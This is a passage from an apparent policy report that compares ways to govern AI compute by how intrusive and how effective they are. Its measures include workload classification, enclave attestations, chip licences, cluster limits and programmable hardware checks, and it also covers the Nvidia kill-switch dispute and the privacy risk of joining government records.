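Both columns use the same classifier, but adding the filter improves both privacy and accuracy, which usually conflict in this field. The filter spares 99,500 jobs from any analysis of their signals, and about 5 innocent customers have to explain themselves instead of 1,000. If a regulator could investigate only 100 alarms, chosen at random, it would find about 2 of the undeclared runs without the filter and all 19 with it.

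A developer can evade the filter by splitting a run into pieces that fall below the limit. If four of the 20 runs escaped this way, the classifier would catch about 15 of the other 16. The provider could respond by lowering the limit. Even if that left 2,000 jobs to classify instead of 500, there would be only about 20 false alarms.

Heim and colleagues thought that even a 5 per cent error rate might be too high in practice, given the consequences of reporting an innocent customer to a regulator. Rahman and Tajdari reported a false-alarm rate of 3.06 per cent, but this applies to a single 30-second window. A day has 2,880 such windows, so at that rate an innocent job running all day would trigger about 88 alarms. Training also made up 62 per cent of their runs, a far higher share than a provider looking for undeclared runs would face.

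Kimpson reduces false alarms by raising an alarm only when three of five successive windows look wrong. But one false alarm per 8.8 hours on one chip would still mean about 13,600 a day across our firm's 5,000. That rate rests on a single event, which happened while the chip was idle, so it can't serve as a forecast. It does show why a verifier has to combine evidence from many chips before alerting anyone, looking for the hundreds of simultaneous alarms that a real training run would set off.

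### Proving one fact and hiding the rest

A customer who is wrongly flagged may have no good way to prove it, because opening its files would expose the secrets it most wants to protect. Another possibility is confidential computing, which relies on a trusted execution environment, or enclave, a sealed part of a processor that even the machine's owner is not supposed to be able to read. H100s and recent server processors from Intel and AMD support this.

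Suppose our firm wants to prove that its run stayed below 10²⁶ FLOP.

1. The firm and the regulator agree on a small program that counts operations and gives only a yes or a no.
2. The firm runs its job with that program inside the enclave.
3. The processor computes a fingerprint of the software it has loaded and signs the fingerprint and the answer with a secret key. This signed statement is called an attestation.
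4. The regulator checks the signature and confirms that the fingerprint matches the agreed program.

An attestation gives the regulator one fact without revealing the training text or the model. In principle, a customer could also prove that it ran a particular safety test or left out a particular dataset. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) suggests that future secure hardware could verify how much reinforcement learning a developer had done, which power readings alone may never show. An attestation covers only the equipped machines, so it can't rule out a second run in another building.

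Providers already sell confidential computing, mainly to protect customers' secrets, but using it to prove facts to outsiders is much less mature. Heim and colleagues wrote in 2024 that nobody had fully validated such proofs in production. Later work is mostly prototypes. In *Towards TEE-Certified DP* (2026), an enclave recomputes a random sample of training steps and certifies that the developer followed a declared privacy method. Sampling reduces the computation needed. *WarpGuard* (2026) records which parts of a program a chip executed. On one benchmark, the overhead was 9.3 times with detailed tracing and 1.3 times with coarser tracing.

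Researchers have also repeatedly broken Intel's and AMD's enclaves, and Nvidia does not claim that its version protects against advanced physical attacks, according to Monfared, Ganji and colleagues (2026) in *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance*. They add that the H100 has no tamper-proof log of its own use.

How much this matters depends on who has physical possession of the hardware. Our firm rents its chips and can't take them apart, so a regulator that trusts the provider could rely heavily on an attestation. A government that owns its data centres could take as long as it needed to attack the hardware. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) says that confirming a property of all of a model's inference may require new chips or secure enclosures around existing ones, and predicts that any treaty in the near future will depend on low-tech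 methods.

### Intrusion profiles

The ratings below assume that the provider filters jobs by size, then runs the classifier, and tells the regulator only about alarms that the customer can't explain. In coarse classification, the provider labels a job as training, inference or other work, then deletes the raw signals. In fine classification, the provider keeps detailed signals to identify things such as the model's design and how the customer divides the work. In content inspection, officials read the code, data and model once per job.

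| Dimension | Coarse classification | Fine classification | Content inspection |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it reveals | Middle to high | High | High |
| Uninvolved parties covered | Low | Low | Middle to high |
| Detail and continuity | Middle | High | Middle |
| Who holds the record | Low to middle | Low to middle | Middle |
| Ease of reuse | Low to middle | Middle | High |
| Security weakness | Low to middle | Middle | High |
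| Can stop lawful activity | Low | Low | Middle |

Coarse classification is no worse than the other two on any dimension, and better on most. Fine classification rates high for what it reveals because signals can carry content. Gargiulo and Kulp cite research in which outsiders used physical signals to recover a model's design and weights, and to reconstruct users' text. A provider that keeps fast, detailed recordings is therefore storing more than usage data. Rahman and Tajdari call their once-a-second counters privacy-preserving, which is fair compared with reading someone's files.

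Content inspection also exposes information about people in the training data, such as a hospital's patients, and it has to get past encryption, which the law may protect. It rates middle in the last row because a customer that refuses to open its files can't rent compute. The other two could also move up if providers suspended jobs until customers responded to an alarm.

*Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall et al., 2025) warns that hardware built to monitor the largest models could also be used to watch people who use chips legitimately. The size filter is the main protection against this, so it belongs in the law rather than in a setting that an agency can change.

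### How many runs each version could stop

In the earlier example, 40 of 100 undeclared runs used rented compute, and a provider's classifier can cover only those. Suppose, using invented figures, that a quarter of the 40 move to uncovered chips when classification begins, but half move when officials start reading content.

| | Coarse classification | Fine classification | Content inspection |
|---|---|---|---|
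| Runs that remain | 30 | 30 | 20 |
| Share detected, with disguises | 60% | 80% | 100% |
| Runs detected | 18 | 24 | 20 |
| Runs stopped, if half the detections lead to action | 9 | 12 | 10 |

Content inspection has the best detector but stops fewer runs than fine classification, because it drives more customers away. If only a quarter of customers left, as with the other two, it would stop 15 runs. Nobody has measured how customers would react, so the ranking of the last two columns is uncertain.

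The assumed share of detections that lead to action, one half, is higher than for location checks because a classifier can recognise a 90-day run in its first days, when the provider can still question the customer and end the rental.

Fine classification stops three more runs than coarse classification, but it requires keeping detailed recordings of all 500 large jobs. A provider could get part of that gain with fewer recordings by using fine classification only where the coarse score is uncertain. The provider should not limit it to jobs that have already triggered an alarm, because the coarse classifier will have passed any well-disguised run. The provider could also let customers in the uncertain group clear themselves with an attestation instead of undergoing fine classification.

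## On-chip enforcement

On-chip enforcement has the chip itself apply the rule. Unlike workload classification, it doesn't rely on someone at the provider to act on an alarm.

### Chips that report and chips that refuse

A chip with on-chip enforcement blocks an operation itself, before any official knows about it, whereas one that only answers a location signal or signs an attestation leaves any action to officials. Some companies already sell chips that block functions for commercial reasons. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of Intel On Demand, which requires customers to buy a licence to unlock some of a processor's functions.

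A chip that refuses needs stronger hardware than one that only reports. Petrie and Aarne (2025) explain in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* that a tamper-evident enclosure is enough for a chip that reports. If an inspector finds a broken seal, the regulator can stop trusting that chip's reports and penalise its owner. But the seal doesn't stop an owner who is willing to get caught, so a chip that refuses needs an enclosure that permanently disables it before the owner can get past the check.

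### A licence that runs out

In *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls*, Petrie (2024) describes a simple licence that a manufacturer could add through a firmware update. Each licence is a small file containing the chip's device number, a licence number and an allowance of clock cycles, the basic time steps in which a chip works. The licence would work as follows for the 5,000 H100s that our firm rents.

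1. The compute provider, as the chips' owner, sends the regulator their device numbers.
2. If the regulator approves, it signs a licence for each chip with its private key.
3. The provider loads the licences. Each chip checks the signature against the regulator's public key, which the manufacturer has stored in the firmware. It also checks that the device number is its own and that the licence number is higher than any it has used.
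4. The chip records the licence number in memory that the owner can't easily rewrite. It then works normally while the allowance counts down.
5. At zero, the chip looks for another licence. If it finds none, it halts.

Petrie's example licence allows 10¹⁵ cycles. An H100 runs at roughly 1.7 billion cycles per second, so the licence would last

10¹⁵ ÷ (1.7 × 10⁹) ≈ 590,000 seconds,

or just under a week. Our firm's 90-day run would need 14 licences per chip, 70,000 in all. Software could handle most of this, but the chip's memory may be a problem. Petrie suggests recording used licences in eFuses, tiny links that a chip can burn only once, and guesses that a chip may have only tens or hundreds to spare. At one fuse per licence, 100 fuses would last less than two years.

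The chip doesn't have to send out any data while it works, so the design suits data centres that stay off the internet. The regulator learns who owns which chips and, from the number of licences used, roughly how much the chips run. By default, it doesn't learn who rents them or what for. Petrie notes that the application form could include questions about purpose and location, so the design's privacy depends partly on which questions the form includes.

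*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) points out that a chip's owner controls which messages reach it and could block a regulator's "stop" command. Licences that expire avoid this problem, because the regulator can shut the chip down by not sending a new one. The drawback is that an honest owner's chips also stop if the regulator's office fails to send the next licence.

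The penalty for an expired licence can be milder than stopping the chip altogether. O'Gara and colleagues suggest that the chip could slow down or lose one function, such as memory transfers.

### A limit on how chips connect

Large training runs need thousands of chips that constantly exchange data, so limiting the connections between chips can prevent such runs while leaving each chip usable. RAND's Gabriel Kulp and colleagues proposed one such limit, called the fixed set, in 2024. O'Gara and colleagues describe it as a pod of chips that can exchange data quickly with each other but only slowly with anything outside the pod.

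Suppose pods are jointly training a model with 100 billion weights and must exchange 2 bytes per weight, or 200 gigabytes in total, after each step. A link of 400 gigabits per second carries that in 4 seconds, but a 1-gigabit link takes about 27 minutes. The 1-gigabit link could still carry about 30,000 chatbot answers of 4 kilobytes each per second. A 1-gigabit limit would therefore make joint training across pods very slow but hardly affect a company that runs finished models.

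Each chip has to store the identities of the others in its pod and test for unauthorised changes. If it detects a new chip or altered firmware, it disables itself. No information needs to leave the pod, and nobody needs to hold a key after the factory has set the limit. However, chips in large clusters fail regularly, and O'Gara and colleagues leave open how an owner could replace one without breaking the seal on the whole pod.

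An adjustable cap would make replacement easier. Each chip would check the cryptographic identity of the chips it connects to, and a regulator could raise or lower the number of connections allowed. Our firm would need a cap of at least 5,000. However, the regulator would again hold a key, and could shrink a lawful cluster in the middle of a run.

In both versions, an attacker may need to compromise only a few devices to link many pods, whereas getting round a licence means defeating every chip. Developers are also learning to train with less communication between sites, which would make a slow link less of an obstacle.

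### Programmable checks

The most ambitious design is the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or flexHEG. *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEG)* (2024), an early memo, starts from the problem that governments can impose safety rules only if they are sure that no credible AI effort would break them. Petrie and colleagues propose sealing each AI chip in an enclosure with a second processor, the guarantee processor, which handles everything that goes in or out. The rules it enforces are software, so the authorised parties can change them without new hardware.

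Suppose several governments agree that nobody may use more than 10²⁵ FLOP to train a model without their approval.

1. Each guarantee processor counts its chip's operations and attaches a signed record to every intermediate result.
2. When chips combine their results, the processors combine the records without counting anything twice.
3. Before each further step, the processors check the total. Our firm's run would reach the limit on about day 78, and they would block any operation that took it further. The chips could still do other work.
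4. If the firm wants to prove that an earlier model stayed below the limit, the processors can sign a statement to that effect without revealing the exact figure.

The guarantee processor needs access to far more than a licence check does, including the data and instructions that pass through the chip. The firm's secrets are therefore safe only if the enclosure is sound and the code does what it should. For this reason, Petrie and colleagues want the whole design to be open source.

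Anyone from the chip's owner to a group of states could control the rules. The guarantee processor might block the chip unless the owner installs a firmware update about every three months, which would give whoever signs the updates much the same power as a licensing office. If someone tries to open the enclosure, the device erases its secret keys and can also destroy the chip by blowing fuses. Petrie and colleagues would keep this tamper response separate from the guarantee processor so that nobody could trigger it remotely.

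Even a perfect check can measure only the computation. The computation used to find software flaws may be the same whether the customer intends to repair or exploit them. Developers can also combine several smaller models into a larger system, so a per-model limit may not constrain the whole system.

### Little disclosure, great power

Of the five measures, on-chip enforcement can be the most coercive, even though it can also disclose the least about a firm. A licensed firm could obey the law and keep its name, code and data private, yet still lose its computing run because an official did not sign a file.

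A general rule is harder to abuse than a licence, because a licensing office can single out one company. But Petrie and colleagues concede that whoever sets the rules could "very cheaply exert great power" over how people use the devices. They suggest two limits on this power. First, an owner could bind its own chips to a rule for a fixed period, in return for a similar promise from a rival. Second, chips could have a baseline, which Petrie and colleagues compare to a bill of rights, that always permits small clusters and approved work, even after a licence expires. The baseline would protect owners better than a regulator's promise, but any flaw in it would be very hard to fix.

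False alarms would matter even with an honest regulator. Suppose each chip wrongly stops once in ten years. Over 90 days, 5,000 chips would produce about

5,000 × 90 ÷ 3,650 ≈ 123

false stops, more than one a day. If each stop halted the whole run for an hour, our firm would lose nearly 6 per cent of its time. Petrie and Aarne roughly guess that developers would tolerate 1 to 2 per cent in extra costs in typical cases and 5 per cent where regulations demand it. To lose only 1 per cent of its time, the firm would need chips that wrongly stopped about once in 57 years.

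An owner can prepare for a failure at the licensing office by storing several licences, as Petrie suggests. But if a chip holds 14 days' worth, it can keep running for 14 days after the regulator decides to stop it. If the regulator wants to be able to intervene within a day, a one-day outage at the licensing office could stop everyone's chips.

Someone who stole the regulator's key could sign licences for their own chips but couldn't shut down anyone else's, because a licence only gives permission. To stop honest users, an attacker would have to disable the licensing office or destroy its key. The manufacturer's firmware-signing key is more dangerous, because its holder could rewrite the licence check.

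Petrie suggests that several regulators could share the power to sign. The table is based on the assumption that each office is unavailable on 1 per cent of days, independently of the others.

| Who has to sign | Keys a thief needs | Who can block a licence | Days without new licences |
|---|---|---|---|
| One office | 1 | That office | 1% |
| Any two of three offices | 2 | Any two offices | 0.03% |
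| All three offices | 3 | Any one office | 3% |

Requiring all three signatures gives the best protection against theft, but it triples the outages and gives every office a veto. Requiring two of the three is better on every count than relying on a single office, but it would not protect a company that two of the offices wanted to punish.

### The kill-switch dispute

China's cyber regulator summoned Nvidia in summer 2025 to answer questions about the H20. PC Gamer's *There is no such thing as a good secret backdoor* reports that Nvidia had made this chip for the Chinese market to comply with American export rules, and that the United States had recently lifted its restrictions on it. According to *Nvidia warns of disaster*, the regulator attributed its claims about tracking and remote shutdown to American AI experts. CPO Magazine's *Nvidia Denies Chinese Accusations of Backdoor “Kill Switch”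 in AI Chips* reports that the regulator also demanded documentation of the alleged backdoor.

Nvidia also faced pressure in Washington. Slashdot's *Nvidia Rejects US Demand For Backdoors in AI Chips* cites a report that the Chip Security Act, as introduced that May, did not rule out remote kill switches.

Nvidia's chief security officer, David Reber, responded in *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*. He repeated the company's denial that its chips have kill switches or backdoors, and argued that they never should. He wrote that a built-in switch creates a single point of failure that hackers could exploit, in chips that also run medical scanners and air-traffic radar. He compared it to a car dealer keeping a remote control for the customer's parking brake. Nvidia prefers to offer monitoring software that customers choose to use.

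Reber's historical example is the Clipper chip, which the US National Security Agency developed to encrypt communications while letting the government decrypt them. Researchers found serious flaws after its introduction in 1993, and distrust of the chip helped prevent wide adoption. The example shows that buyers may reject hardware with a government key inside. But a licence check, unlike the Clipper chip, need not give officials access to any content.

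Nvidia's argument is strongest against hidden switches, but none of the published proposals considered here depends on secrecy. The parking-brake comparison also applies to open licences, because the owner would know about the switch but not control it. However, Nvidia has not always objected to limiting what owners can do with its chips. In 2021 it restricted cryptocurrency mining on some of them, which Petrie thinks was probably harder to implement than a licence check.

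Proponents have proposed safeguards in response. O'Gara and colleagues want exemptions and legal limits much like those that Sastry and colleagues proposed, and suggest that chips could also accept only updates that several countries had approved. *New funding round on hardware-enabled mechanisms (HEMs)*, a call for research proposals, gives priority to local checks that keep other information private. Under export controls, for example, a chip would have to show which country it is in but not its exact location.

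An open design would also answer part of China's complaint. A company can't easily prove that a secret design contains no hidden switch, so a denial like Nvidia's does little to resolve the concern. Buyers would have better evidence than a denial if they could inspect the relevant code and take sample chips apart. But they would also see that the chip has a switch, and would have to trust whoever controlled it.

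Buyers' willingness to accept such chips may depend on the alternative. In a 2024 study, RAND sought technical features that could exempt chips from export controls, according to the study's subtitle in Longterm Wiki's *RAND's research on Hardware-Enabled Governance Mechanisms*. CNAS (2024), a Washington think tank, similarly recommended that the Commerce Department exempt chips with approved security features from new export restrictions. A licensed chip is the less restrictive option for a buyer who otherwise couldn't get the chips, but a new burden for an American company that can already buy them freely. Nvidia warns of lost trust in its post but doesn't estimate lost sales.

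### What exists and what needs building

Shipped chips already have some of the features that licences need. Nvidia's documentation for the H100 describes secure boot, which accepts only firmware that the manufacturer has signed, and protection against reinstalling older versions. Petrie infers from this that the H100 has the essential features, though it may not have enough secure memory to record the use of licences. Licences also need a meter that the chip's owner can't reset. Existing chips count operations, but O'Gara and colleagues point out that users can reset these counters.

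The H100 can encrypt its traffic with the server's main processor. To limit cluster size with encryption, designers would probably also have to encrypt the much faster links between AI chips. Programmable checks need the most new work, including a guarantee processor that outsiders can audit, ways to combine records from thousands of chips, and an enclosure that lets heat escape but keeps intruders out. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) therefore calls flexHEGs conceptual and recommends pursuing licences and fixed sets in parallel.

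In 2024 Petrie estimated that licence firmware could reach new and existing chips within a year. The United States has not required the firmware, so the estimate is untested. Owners of existing chips would have to install the update, which a smuggler has no reason to do. Petrie suggests making installation a condition of future purchases or of the warranty.

New hardware would take longer. Petrie and Aarne allow 1 to 4 years to change all the leading chip designs, then 2.7 to 3.9 years for newer chips to displace older ones from frontier development, for a total of 3.7 to 7.9 years. If manufacturers began in January 2027, the change would be complete between late 2030 and late 2034. This range assumes that the total amount of compute keeps growing fast. If growth slowed, newer chips would take longer to displace older ones. Petrie and Aarne recognised that integrated hardware would be slower,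 so they hoped to deploy flexHEGs by 2027 by adding parts to existing designs.

Resistance to physical attack is the least certain part of on-chip enforcement. O'Gara and colleagues distinguish three kinds of opponent: those who spend little and want to avoid discovery, those who spend heavily but still want to avoid it, and those who spend heavily and don't mind being discovered. A commercial cloud company will usually belong to the first group, but a state that has decided to leave an agreement may belong to the third.

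Engineers have long built devices that erase their keys when someone opens them, such as IBM's security modules. But much of the research concerns smart cards and other low-power chips, while an AI chip draws hundreds of watts and needs intensive cooling. As of 2025, researchers had not tested the existing protections extensively on AI chips, according to O'Gara and colleagues, and equipment for attacking hardware was getting cheaper. The newer *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* still describes the 20 mechanisms it assesses as largely unexamined from an engineering perspective. So the evidence supports using these designs to make cheating harder, but not yet relying on them against a determined government.

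### Intrusion profiles

The ratings assume that only data-centre AI chips carry the mechanism. One regulator issues licences about once a week, and applications name only the owner and the chips. The cluster limit is fixed at the factory, and several states must approve any change to the programmable rules.

| Dimension | Renewable licence | Fixed cluster limit | Programmable checks |
|---|---|---|---|
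| What it reveals | Low to middle | Low | Low |
| Uninvolved parties covered | Middle | Low to middle | Middle |
| Detail and continuity | Low to middle | Low | Low to middle |
| Who holds the record | Middle | Low | Low |
| Ease of reuse | Low to middle | Low | Middle |
| Security weakness | High | Low to middle | High |
| Can stop lawful activity | High | Middle to high | High |

The fixed limit is less intrusive than the licence on every dimension, and no worse than programmable checks on any. It mainly burdens lawful developers who need a larger cluster, but it can also disable a pod by mistake. Programmable checks have a middle rating for reuse because an update could make the same processor enforce an unrelated rule or report more information. That rating would fall to low if owners used the guarantee processor only to prove facts, with no power to block.

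### How much each design could stop

Licensing does not detect violations, because a chip with a valid licence will run any job, but it lets the government act on violations that inspectors find. In the earlier example, inspectors found about 8 of the 56 diversions still within reach of an export rule, but the government stopped only 2 because the chips had usually gone. If those chips needed licences, the government could refuse to renew them, which would stop about 7 of the diversions even if smugglers defeated the mechanism in one case in ten.

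A fixed cluster limit can prevent an oversized training run without anyone having to detect it, but only on chips that have the limit. It does not stop smugglers who want chips for inference.

Programmable checks detect a violation and act on it immediately. The next table uses invented figures for 100 undeclared training runs that break a compute limit.

| | First year | Once most new clusters use the chips | Same coverage, against a state that attacks the hardware openly |
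|---|---|---|---|
| Runs planned on equipped chips | 8 | 60 | 60 |
| Runs left after a quarter move elsewhere | 6 | 45 | 45 |
| Share in which the check holds | 80% | 80% | 20% |
| Runs stopped | About 5 | 36 | 9 |

Replacing older chips accounts for the entire gain from 5 to 36, which is why the long lead times matter so much. Weaker tamper resistance then lowers the figure from 36 to 9, but nobody has measured how well AI chips resist tampering.

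The benefit would also shrink with time. *The Economics of AI Counterproliferation* (Sytsma, 2026) models how falling costs enlarge the group of actors with a reason to acquire a dangerous capability once a leading developer has demonstrated it. If the compute needed for a given capability halves every year, a run that takes 5,000 chips today will take 625 in three years. A manufacturer can't shrink the pods it has already sold. Regulators could lower the limit in a programmable check, but each reduction would subject additional lawful developers to it.

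## The five measures ranked, alone and in combination

The five measures burden people in such different ways that they can't be put in a single order from mild to severe. But some designs are milder than others regardless of how much weight one gives to privacy, security or the freedom to compute.

### One table

Scores on each of the seven dimensions of intrusion run from 1 (low) to 5 (high). The "Example" column shows how many of 100 planned violations each variant dealt with in the invented examples. D stands for diversions, B for barred rentals, A for attacks from rented servers and T for undeclared training runs.

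Readiness is "now" if something similar already operates, "near" if only engineering remains, "research" if nobody has a working prototype, and "concept" if nobody has a clear way to build it. Evidence is "fair" if it comes from experiments or comparable schemes, and "thin" if it comes from small tests or analogy.

| Variant | Reveals | Uninvolved parties | Detail | Holder | Reuse | Security | Stops work | Example | Readiness | Evidence |
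|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quarterly totals | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 D | Now | Fair |
| Registry alone | 2 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 1 | Almost 0 D | Near | Thin |
| Registry with inspections | 3 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 1 | 2 D | Near | Fair |
| Registry with timed signals | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 1 | 11 D | Near | Thin |
| Customer checks, very large only | 3 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 3 | At most 2 A | Near | Thin |
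| Customer checks, November 2026 rule | 3 | 3 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 4 | 25 B | Now | Thin |
| Customer checks, all foreign | 3 | 5 | 3 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 7 A | Near | Thin |
| Coarse classification | 4 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 9 T | Near | Fair |
| Fine classification | 5 | 1 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 1 | 12 T | Near | Fair |
| Content inspection | 5 | 4 | 3 | 3 | 5 | 5 | 3 | 10 T | Now, unless encrypted | Thin |
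| Renewable licence | 2 | 3 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 5 | 5 | 7 D, with inspections | Research | Designs only |
| Fixed cluster limit | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 | No estimate | Concept | Designs only |
| Programmable checks | 1 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 5 | 5 | 5 to 36 T | Research | Designs only |

The table leaves out the EU's energy scheme, which doesn't count AI chips, and the 2024 US reporting proposal, which would have required much more than totals.

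The figures in the example column are invented and the measures have different goals, so the column does not rank them. Checks on very large customers look weak only because in the example they are applied to hackers, while their threshold is meant for frontier training. The largest figure, 36 for programmable checks, also has the weakest evidence.

### What dominance can settle

The 13 variants form 78 pairs. Dominance (no worse on any dimension and better on at least one) orders 17 of them:

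- Quarterly totals dominate the registry with timed signals, the November rule, content inspection and the renewable licence.
- The registry alone dominates both versions with checks, and all three dominate content inspection.
- Checks on very large customers dominate the other two customer schemes and content inspection.
- Coarse classification dominates fine classification and content inspection.
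- The fixed cluster limit dominates the other two on-chip designs and the November rule.

No option in the table dominates quarterly totals, the registry alone, checks on very large customers, coarse classification or the fixed cluster limit, which are one variant of each measure. So none of the five measures is the mildest overall, but each measure that appears in several variants has a mildest variant.

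The choice of variant often matters more than the choice of measure. One option dominates the other in 8 of the 12 pairs within the same measure, but in only 9 of the 66 pairs that cross measures, and content inspection is the worse option in five of those nine. The clearest case is customer verification, where "KYC" can mean either the frontier-training threshold or the rule for all foreign customers, although the two differ by four points on how many uninvolved people they affect.

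Neither a broad identity file nor a chip licence dominates the other. The licence is better on four dimensions: it reveals less, covers fewer uninvolved people, keeps a coarser record and is harder to reuse. With the licence, the regulator wouldn't learn that our firm rents the 5,000 chips. But the regulator could halt the firm's run in week seven by withholding a signature, and a thief who stole the firmware key could do worse. The identity file can delay the firm at the start but can't affect a job that is already running.

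Some of these results depend on a single rating. Quarterly totals don't dominate the bare registry, because four filings a year are slightly more detailed than one entry with occasional updates. If providers filed only once a year, the totals would dominate all three versions of the registry. Dominance also compares only burdens. The fixed cluster limit intrudes less than the November rule, but it can't be used to identify customers.

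### Changing the weights

Adding up the points, and then giving one dimension as much weight as the other six combined, helps show how far the other places in the ranking depend on values. The totals assume that every step on the scale is the same size, which nobody has established, so only large changes mean much. An equals sign marks a tie.

| Variant | All equal | What it reveals counts most | Security weakness counts most | Power to stop work counts most |
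|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quarterly totals | 1= | 1= | 1= | 1 |
| Fixed cluster limit | 1= | 1= | 1= | 8 |
| Registry alone | 3= | 3= | 5= | 2= |
| Coarse classification | 3= | 9= | 3 | 2= |
| Registry with inspections | 5= | 6= | 7 | 4 |
| Customer checks, very large only | 5= | 6= | 4 | 7 |
| Registry with timed signals | 7 | 5 | 10 | 5 |
| Customer checks, November 2026 rule | 8= | 9= | 5= | 10 |
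| Fine classification | 8= | 12 | 8 | 6 |
| Programmable checks | 8= | 3= | 11 | 12 |
| Customer checks, all foreign | 11= | 11 | 9 | 9 |
| Renewable licence | 11= | 8 | 12 | 13 |
| Content inspection | 13 | 13 | 13 | 11 |

If security matters most, timed signals fall from seventh to tenth, because one flaw in their software could affect every chip that runs it. Inspections then look better, although they let an outsider into the building. If the power to stop lawful work matters most, the fixed cluster limit falls from joint first to eighth. Content inspection also moves ahead of the licence and the programmable checks, so officials reading a hospital's patient records would count as less restrictive than a chip that sends out nothing. Few people would accept that ranking, which is a reason not to let one dimension outweigh all the others.

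Quarterly totals stay first in all four columns. They would fall to fifth if the ranking gave the most weight to who holds the record, because the filings go to a regulator. Splitting the figures among several organisations would solve that problem.

The broad identity file and the licence tie when all dimensions count equally, but a slightly different spacing of the scale could put either one ahead.

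### Rankings by feasibility

Published comparisons mostly rank measures by whether anyone can build them. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (April 2026) sorts 20 hardware mechanisms into monitoring, verification and enforcement, and rates each as currently deployable, near-term, in need of research and development, or speculative. The readiness column above largely follows these ratings. Where its sources disagreed, the paper took the more cautious view. This may be why it rates hardware licences as in need of research and development, although Petrie thought in 2024 that firmware could deliver them within a year.

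The paper then assesses how well each mechanism suits four settings: regulation within one country, an agreement between two states, a treaty with its own verification body, and voluntary action by industry. A single country can manage with providers' billing records, customer verification, workload classification and the provider's power to close accounts. Two rival states would also need location tracking and controls on chipmaking equipment. A treaty would rely mainly on the least mature mechanisms, all of which still need research: on-chip metering, cryptographic proof of how a developer trained a model, programmable checks and off-switches.

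Physical inspection is an exception, since it also belongs to the treaty core and inspectors could start now. The paper cites estimates that the other mechanisms would take 18 months to 4 years to develop and another 4 years to deploy widely. If work began in January 2027, they would be in wide use between mid-2032 and the end of 2034. The paper predicts that the concentration of chipmaking, which lets a few governments impose such designs, will erode sometime between 2032 and 2036. These dates are rough, and the feasibility ratings are one author's reading of the literature, but they suggest that a government can't wait for a treaty before starting on the hardware.

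The taxonomy does not score intrusion, though the paper discusses privacy and sovereignty at length. It comes closest with remote disablement, which it rates as technically in need of research but politically speculative, because states would object to a foreign off-switch. This rating treats intrusion as an obstacle to adoption. A government that could impose the switch on weaker countries would not face that obstacle, but the switch would be just as intrusive.

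*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) also notes that methods vary in intrusiveness, and groups ten of them by the access they require. Inspections need a country's permission, for example, while satellite imagery and customs data do not. But the access a method requires is a poor guide to how intrusive it is, because the methods that need no permission include financial monitoring and electricity data obtained by espionage, which can reveal a great deal about people without their consent.

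Sources also use "feasible" to cover different things. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* rates a registry of chip owners and locations as highly feasible within a year. Krawec (2026), in *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, rates a hardware inventory for each data centre as low in feasibility because no central body exists to demand it. Her inventory would also list memory, storage, network equipment and cooling. Both judgements can be right, since a ministry could set up a national chip register long before states agreed on an international one.

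*Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) separates agreements that states could verify today from those they could verify after five years of serious effort, and puts rules on data-centre computation in the second group. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) compares the advantages and drawbacks of six largely independent layers of verification. It lists maximum transparency into how chips are used as the main advantage of on-chip features. In an intrusion profile, the same transparency would be a burden unless something prevented the verifier from seeing the details. The paper requires every design to protect confidentiality, so that criterion can't help to choose between designs that meet it.

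Feasibility and intrusion are also connected. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* points out that physical access can often substitute for technology that doesn't exist yet. For the fixed cluster limit, the April taxonomy calls a version built into the chip speculative but rates external limits on cluster size as near-term. According to the earlier study, minor changes to existing equipment would be enough if someone monitors the site. A government could therefore have the limit soon, but it would have to send inspectors into the building, which the version rated in the table doesn't require.

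All the ratings above assume commercial data centres. At a military site, even a chip count could be sensitive. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative notes that a scheme reasonable for road-traffic totals may be impractical for state secrets.

### What joined records reveal

Suppose one agency holds a chip registry, a file on large customers and a log of jobs. The registry lists our firm's 5,000 chips by serial number, with their owner and street address. The customer file gives the firm's name, its directors, the investor in Shenzhen and the dates of the contract. The job log contains no names and records only that certain chips ran a training job for 90 days from 1 March, with two interruptions.

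The serial numbers link the log to the registry, which lists the address and the compute provider. The number of chips and the start date can then identify the customer, even though the log doesn't name it. For example, a provider might have 400 customers, of whom 20 rent more than 1,000 chips, two rent about 5,000, and only one of those two started on 1 March.

The agency can see who trained a large model, who owns part of the company, where the work took place and when it went wrong. It can estimate from the number of chips and days that the run cost about $60 million. With the same information, a competitor would know roughly when to expect the new model, and a thief would know which building to target. An official who disliked the firm's investor could find every run that investor had helped pay for. Removing names from the job log would therefore protect the firm only if nobody could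 join the log to the other two files.

The joined file rates at least as badly on each dimension as the worst of its three parts. On ease of reuse, the worst part scores 3 and the joined file scores a worse 5, because joining the parts creates a searchable record of who does what. Someone who assessed the three measures separately would miss this increase.

German constitutional lawyers call the problem additive interference. Buchholz (2024) writes in *Additive Grundrechtseingriffe in der Fallbearbeitung* that the classical proportionality test misses burdens that become excessive only when several interferences combine. Benz (2024) makes the same criticism in *Additive Überwachungsmaßnahmen*, noting that lawyers usually examine surveillance measures one at a time although the state uses several at once.

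The Federal Constitutional Court faced such a case in 2005. Police had tracked a suspect's car by GPS while also using cameras and telephone taps. The court allowed this, but said that the responsible prosecutor must know about every measure in use against the same person. It also ruled out surveillance that could produce a comprehensive profile of someone's personality. Companies have no personality in this sense, so the case is only an analogy for most compute customers, but the duty to know about every measure in use is easy to extend to them.

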